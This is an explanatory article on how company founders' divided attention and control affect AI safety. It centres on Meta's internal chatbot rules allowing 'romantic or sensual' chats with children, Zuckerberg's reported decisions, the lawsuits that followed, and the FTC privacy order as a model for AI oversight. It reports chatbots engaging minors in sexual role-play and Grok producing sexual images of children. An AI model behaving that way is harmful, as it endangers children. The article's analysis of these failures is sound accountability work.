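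Illinois will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can find out whether a company follows its own safety framework, even if its chief executive never reads the framework. But the auditor will have little to check if the framework contains few commitments.

These laws apply to the company that makes Grok, but California's, at least, does not cover the harm to people whose photographs Grok edited. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its examples include cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and help with making biological weapons. Under that law, the company would not have to include thousands of sexual images of children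 in an incident report. An employee who objected to the edit button would have to rely on California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking.

The fines are also small for a company of SpaceX's size. California and New York can each demand up to $1 million for a first violation, and SpaceX's AI business lost that much about every 80 minutes in 2025. SpaceX might worry more about a public report of an incident, or an auditor's finding that it had broken its own promises, because investors and regulators elsewhere could use either one.

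The federal Take It Down Act addresses the harm more directly. Since May 2026 it has required social networks to remove sexual images of real people, including images made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. X has to meet that deadline however Musk divides his time, but the 48 hours begin only after the victim has found the image and complained.

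## Meta's chatbots and rival claims on a founder's attention

A merger of Tesla and SpaceX would have put most of Elon Musk's work under a single board. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, already has that arrangement. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, runs no other company, although he and his wife also lead a philanthropy. He divides his time among social networks, virtual-reality headsets and AI chatbots, but the same directors oversee all of them, and the same shareholders bear the losses if he neglects one. Meta can therefore help show whether a founder's projects can draw his attention away from safety even when he runs only one company.

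### How much Meta's board can do

Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's ten-vote shares, about 13.5% of the company, which give him

(10 × 0.135) / (1 + 9 × 0.135) ≈ 61%

of the votes. If every other shareholder backed a proposal for a report on child safety and he opposed it, the proposal would lose by 61 to 39.

Meta's directors could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg or delay a product, but he can replace them at the next annual election. Asking for information and recording their disagreement in the minutes is less risky for them. These steps don't stop a product, but they make it harder for him to claim later that nobody warned him.

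### The warnings of 2021

In November 2025 Reuters reported on a brief by school districts and other plaintiffs suing Meta in a federal court in Oakland, California. According to Futurism's *Kid Gloves*, which relays the Reuters report, the brief quotes a 2021 text message in which Zuckerberg said child safety was not his top concern when he had "a number of other areas I'm more focused on like building the metaverse", the virtual worlds he wanted people to enter through headsets. Meta's spokesman replied that the plaintiffs relied on cherry-picked quotations and that the company had worked to protect teenagers for more than a decade.

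Few chief executives put their priorities in writing so plainly. But this is one sentence, and the published fragment omits the question he was answering. An executive can also rank child safety below a favourite project and still spend many hours on it. The metaverse was a large commitment. Facebook renamed itself Meta that October, and the division that makes its headsets lost more than $10 billion that year.

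Unanswered warnings would be better evidence of inattention, and the court files contain some. The Los Angeles Times article *Zuckerberg was warned on social media addiction, filing says* (2023) describes a personal warning to Zuckerberg that Meta was not on track with problems such as bullying and compulsive use, and that if Meta did not address them, "these will follow us into the Metaverse". According to the same filing, Meta cut funding for its mental health team. Meta says this is false.

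Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, asked for more money and staff for this work. Futurism writes that Zuckerberg "shot down" Clegg's pleas, but state attorneys general say in a complaint that one request, from August 2021, went unanswered for months. Silence would suggest that Zuckerberg was busy with something else rather than that he had decided against the request. Arturo Béjar, a former child-safety leader at the company, emailed Zuckerberg in October 2021 about harassment of teenagers on Instagram and says he never got a reply. Béjar told a jury in August 2026 that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to put children's safety first, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*.

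Yet Zuckerberg was thinking about the subject that autumn. 9to5Mac describes an email from September 2021 in which he questioned Meta's research into the harms of its own platforms. His concern, at least in that email, was how the research made Meta look. He said that Apple seemed to escape criticism, while Meta reported more child abuse images and so looked as if it had more of them.

He had also made at least one specific safety decision himself. According to the states' complaint, in April 2020 he rejected a proposal to ban image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, saying he had seen no data showing that they did harm. Meta says it bans filters that directly promote such surgery. The metaverse had little to do with this decision, and more free time would have changed it only if he had used it to look for data.

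### What the chatbot standards allowed

In early 2024, Meta released chatbots designed for companionship. Senator Edward Markey had urged Zuckerberg in 2023 to keep teenagers away from the company's chatbots, and he repeated the request in 2025, as he recalls in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* (Markey, 2025).

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, about 200 pages long, classified possible answers as acceptable or unacceptable. One rule read: "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Another passage let a chatbot call a child's body "a work of art". heise online's *US Attorney investigates AI chatbots from Meta and Character.ai* reports that the rules permitted flirting but prohibited explicit descriptions of sex.

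eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* notes that "acceptable" in Meta's chatbot rules did not mean "ideal or even preferable". But the people who build and train a chatbot use such rules to judge its answers, so if the rules allow a romantic reply to a 13-year-old, training will do nothing to make such replies rarer.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to Global News. Meta later said the passages on children were an error. Three departments had missed or accepted those passages, though a reviewer can overlook a few lines in a long document. Nothing published so far shows that Zuckerberg read or approved the standards.

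A chatbot also puts a company in a different position from a social network. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), the Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek distinguishes between letting a user post troubling material and producing it. If a stranger sends a child a sexual message on Instagram, Meta can blame the stranger, but it has no other sender to blame when its own chatbot sends the message.

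### What Zuckerberg reportedly wanted

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained internal Meta emails and messages about the chatbots, and they became public in January 2026. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report published by DZRH News, describes the sequence of events.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he could not defend a product that let adults create romantic companions who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this. In February an employee relayed Zuckerberg's view that chatbots should not have explicit conversations with teenagers, or at least the younger ones, and that adults should not have under-age romantic companions. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg wanted rules "less restrictive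 than proposed", with more emphasis on choice and "non-censorship", and racier conversations for adults.

In March, two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had resisted, "stating Mark decision". Clegg warned in another email that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the product.

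Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that New Mexico cited. Meta accused the state of selecting them misleadingly, and pointed out that even these documents show he wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. An employee who wants to end an argument may also overstate what the chief executive decided, and few colleagues would check because Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes.

If the documents are accurate, Zuckerberg gave the chatbots enough attention to form detailed views and overrode his safety staff on some points, much as Musk reportedly did with Grok's image tool. Sinha, Davis and Clegg could object, but none could hold back the release. There is no public sign that the objections went to the board.

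Closer attention might also have closed the gap between what Zuckerberg wanted and what Meta's chatbots did. In February 2024 he reportedly wanted explicit conversations blocked for younger teenagers. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal found that the chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users of all ages. Either the block was never put in place or it did not work, and nobody with the power to fix the problem seems to have found out for 14 months.

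### What Meta changed

After Reuters asked about the standards, Meta deleted the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. In January 2026, days before the New Mexico trial, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide until it had built a new version. Communicate reported that teenagers could still use the main assistant, Meta AI, and that Meta relied on stated birthdates and its own age predictions to identify them.

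In July 2026 Meta added alerts for parents whose children talk to the assistant about suicide or self-harm (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). In October it let parents see the topics their children ask about, but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). The October change came 31 months after the exchange about the "Mark decision", and a list of topics is a weaker control than the off switch that staff had wanted.

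### Chatbot claims and social media claims

Meta has lost or settled several large cases since the standards became public, but most of the money concerns social media.

| Date | Proceeding | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Inquiry by the Texas attorney general, letter from 44 attorneys general | Chatbots | No known judgment against Meta |
| March 2026 | New Mexico jury | Social media | $375 million in penalties |
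| March 2026 | Los Angeles jury, in a young woman's suit against Meta and Google | Social media | $6 million verdict |
| 6 August 2026 | New Mexico judge | Social media, with one order on chatbots | $567 million and five years of product rules |
| 26 August 2026 | Settlement with more than 50 attorneys general | Social media | Up to $17.1 billion and limits on teenagers' use |

The reaction to the chatbot standards was quick. The attorneys general called themselves "uniformly revolted" in a letter published by their national association (NAAG, 2025). Brazil gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*. But when Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, in January 2026, it sued the start-up Character.AI, as Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First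 State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports.

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, before the companion chatbots existed, alleging that it had misled the public about how safe Facebook and Instagram were for children. Meta answered that it had repeatedly warned parents that harmful content gets past its safeguards (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*). The jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law, penalized at $5,000 each. In the Los Angeles case, jurors did not find Zuckerberg credible as a witness, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*.

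The New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then held that the two networks were a public nuisance, comparing them to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces 567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026), his order requires Meta to stop users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and adults from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. Biedscheid noted that Meta, after arguing at length that teenagers evade its safety tools, "expressed exasperated surprise" that people used the chatbots in unintended ways.

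The judge refused to appoint a child-safety monitor or to change the recommendation algorithms. His order covers only New Mexico, where Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in March 2024. Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures and has said it will appeal, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

Meta reached the national settlement eight days into a trial in Oakland at which Zuckerberg was due to testify, and it admitted no wrongdoing. About $12 billion of the money is guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California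 Attorney General, 2026) also lists a ban on cosmetic-surgery filters for users under 18, more than six years after Zuckerberg reportedly turned down a ban.

The settlement omits New Mexico's ban on romantic chatbots, which Torrez criticised in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). It leaves room for further cases, because states kept their claims from investigations listed in a separate letter that is not attached to the judgment, as *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (PPC Land, 2026) reports. *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) quotes Colorado's attorney general as saying on the day of the settlement that chatbots "pose a comparable concern". No jury is publicly known to have decided a claim about Meta's chatbots by December 2026.

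Even the large sums are modest for Meta, which earned $59.4 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, or about $650 million a day. The New Mexico judgments equal a day and a half of that revenue. The full national settlement, which Meta will pay over ten years, equals about 26 days.

### How the 2019 privacy order claims Zuckerberg's time

Years before the chatbots, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had found a way to make Zuckerberg spend time on users' privacy. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The FTC concluded that Facebook had broken a 2012 promise to protect users' privacy. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which took effect in April 2020 and lasts 20 years.

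The order requires product teams to assess the privacy risks of each new product, and the assessments go to an outside assessor and to a privacy committee of the board, according to JD Supra. Compliance officers run the privacy programme. The committee approves their appointment, and the FTC states that only the committee, not the chief executive, can remove them.

Every member of the committee must be an independent director. According to Security Magazine, the committee meets at least four times a year, including with the assessor every quarter, and holds four briefings a year on the programme with the full board and Zuckerberg. Only a supermajority of the board can dismiss a member, a protection that few directors of controlled companies have.

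Zuckerberg must then certify to the FTC every quarter that the company complies with the privacy programme, and every year that it complies with the whole order. The compliance officers independently submit their own certificates. Anyone who signs a false certificate risks civil and criminal penalties. Facebook wrote in *FTC Agreement Brings Rigorous New Standards for Protecting Your Privacy* (2019) that the process "stops at the desk of our CEO".

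The FTC's order requires Zuckerberg to deal with privacy at nine fixed times a year, at four briefings and when he signs five certificates, however absorbed he is in headsets or chatbots. He cannot safely sign without asking his staff for evidence, so they have to collect it in advance. Chief executives of all listed companies also sign certificates for the SEC, but they can do so honestly if nobody has told them of a defect. Under the FTC's order, officers whom Zuckerberg cannot dismiss sign separately, so he has good reason to find out what they know.

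The order leaves the decision to him, so he can listen to a briefing, reject the advice and still sign truthfully, provided the programme meets the order's requirements. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the order. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left the company's incentive to collect data unchanged and shielded its executives.

### What the order achieved

Facebook claimed in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) that the agreement had already brought "fundamental changes". By early 2025 Meta said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme. That much spending suggests that the agreement had some effect inside the company, but it does not show that users' data became safer.

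In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully and of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to in the Messenger Kids app. The outside assessor had found gaps in the company's privacy programme, and the FTC considered those gaps a substantial risk to the public. Meta called the accusation a political stunt and challenged the agency in court. The assessor, at least, did its job by reporting weaknesses in a programme that Zuckerberg was certifying every quarter.

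Mandatory reviews can also become routine. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to let AI carry out up to 90% of its risk assessments and was considering automating even those covering AI safety and risks to young people. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle complicated ones.

The order covers privacy, which is mostly a separate problem from chatbots having romantic conversations with children. Meta's staff approved the chatbot standards while Zuckerberg was regularly signing privacy certificates. Requiring a chief executive to attend to one danger may even leave less time for others. Tesla's pay targets might have the same effect.

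### The shareholder suit over privacy

Shareholders first filed a derivative suit against Zuckerberg and other directors over Cambridge Analytica in April 2018. They later added a claim that the board had agreed to pay $5 billion of the company's money in the FTC deal partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025).

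The case went to trial in Delaware on 16 July 2025, the first Caremark (duty of oversight) claim to reach that stage, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) notes. One witness said that the directors had thought Zuckerberg essential to the business and had seen no "indication" that he was personally involved in the Cambridge Analytica lapses (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials*). Tesla's board similarly says that it needs Musk. A board that believes its founder is essential will find it hard to bargain with a regulator against his interests, even if every director acts honestly.

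The parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to appear. Insurers will pay Meta $190 million, less than 3% of the $7 billion or more that the shareholders originally sought. Meta also agreed to strengthen its privacy monitoring, make it harder to retaliate against employees who report privacy problems, and adopt a code of conduct for directors that covers conflicts of interest, according to Insurance Journal. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick's court approved the deal in April 2026. Because the trial ended early, no judge decided whether the directors had failed in their duty or overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg.

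### Copying the order for AI safety

A similar order for AI would need a safety officer whom only independent directors can remove, and a certificate about specific facts, because a claim like "our chatbot is safe" is too vague to be proved false. Zuckerberg could certify, for example, that he had read every serious unresolved objection from the safety staff and answered each one in writing.

Under such a rule, Sinha's objection of January 2024 would have gone onto a list that the safety officer sent to the committee, and the directors would have discussed the list with Zuckerberg at the next quarterly briefing. By April, 16 months before Reuters published the standards, they would have known whether he had rejected parental controls and why. They could not have outvoted him as shareholders, but he would have had to defend his decision to people who had seen the objection.

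This would suit a chief executive with several companies better than a 40-hour clause would. Almost any executive could make time for nine appointments a year, and failing to sign would itself violate the order. Musk could run SpaceX but would still have to answer each open warning about Tesla's cameras by the end of the quarter.

One practical obstacle is that the FTC obtained its order from a company it accused of breaking an earlier one. Most AI developers would therefore face such terms only after an offence of their own, unless legislators imposed them on everyone. Staff might also stop putting objections in writing if each one went to the chief executive, or lawyers might soften the objections first. The protection against retaliation in Meta's shareholder settlement would help if it covered safety as well as privacy.

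Certificates would do little to restrain a founder who reads every objection and goes ahead anyway, so someone else needs the power to stop a release. The FTC proposed a similar power in 2023, when it sought to bar Meta from launching new or modified products until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. A version for AI could require an outside test of a companion chatbot, using accounts registered to children, before its release. This would also delay harmless products, and the assessor would need enough independence to refuse a company that pays its fees.
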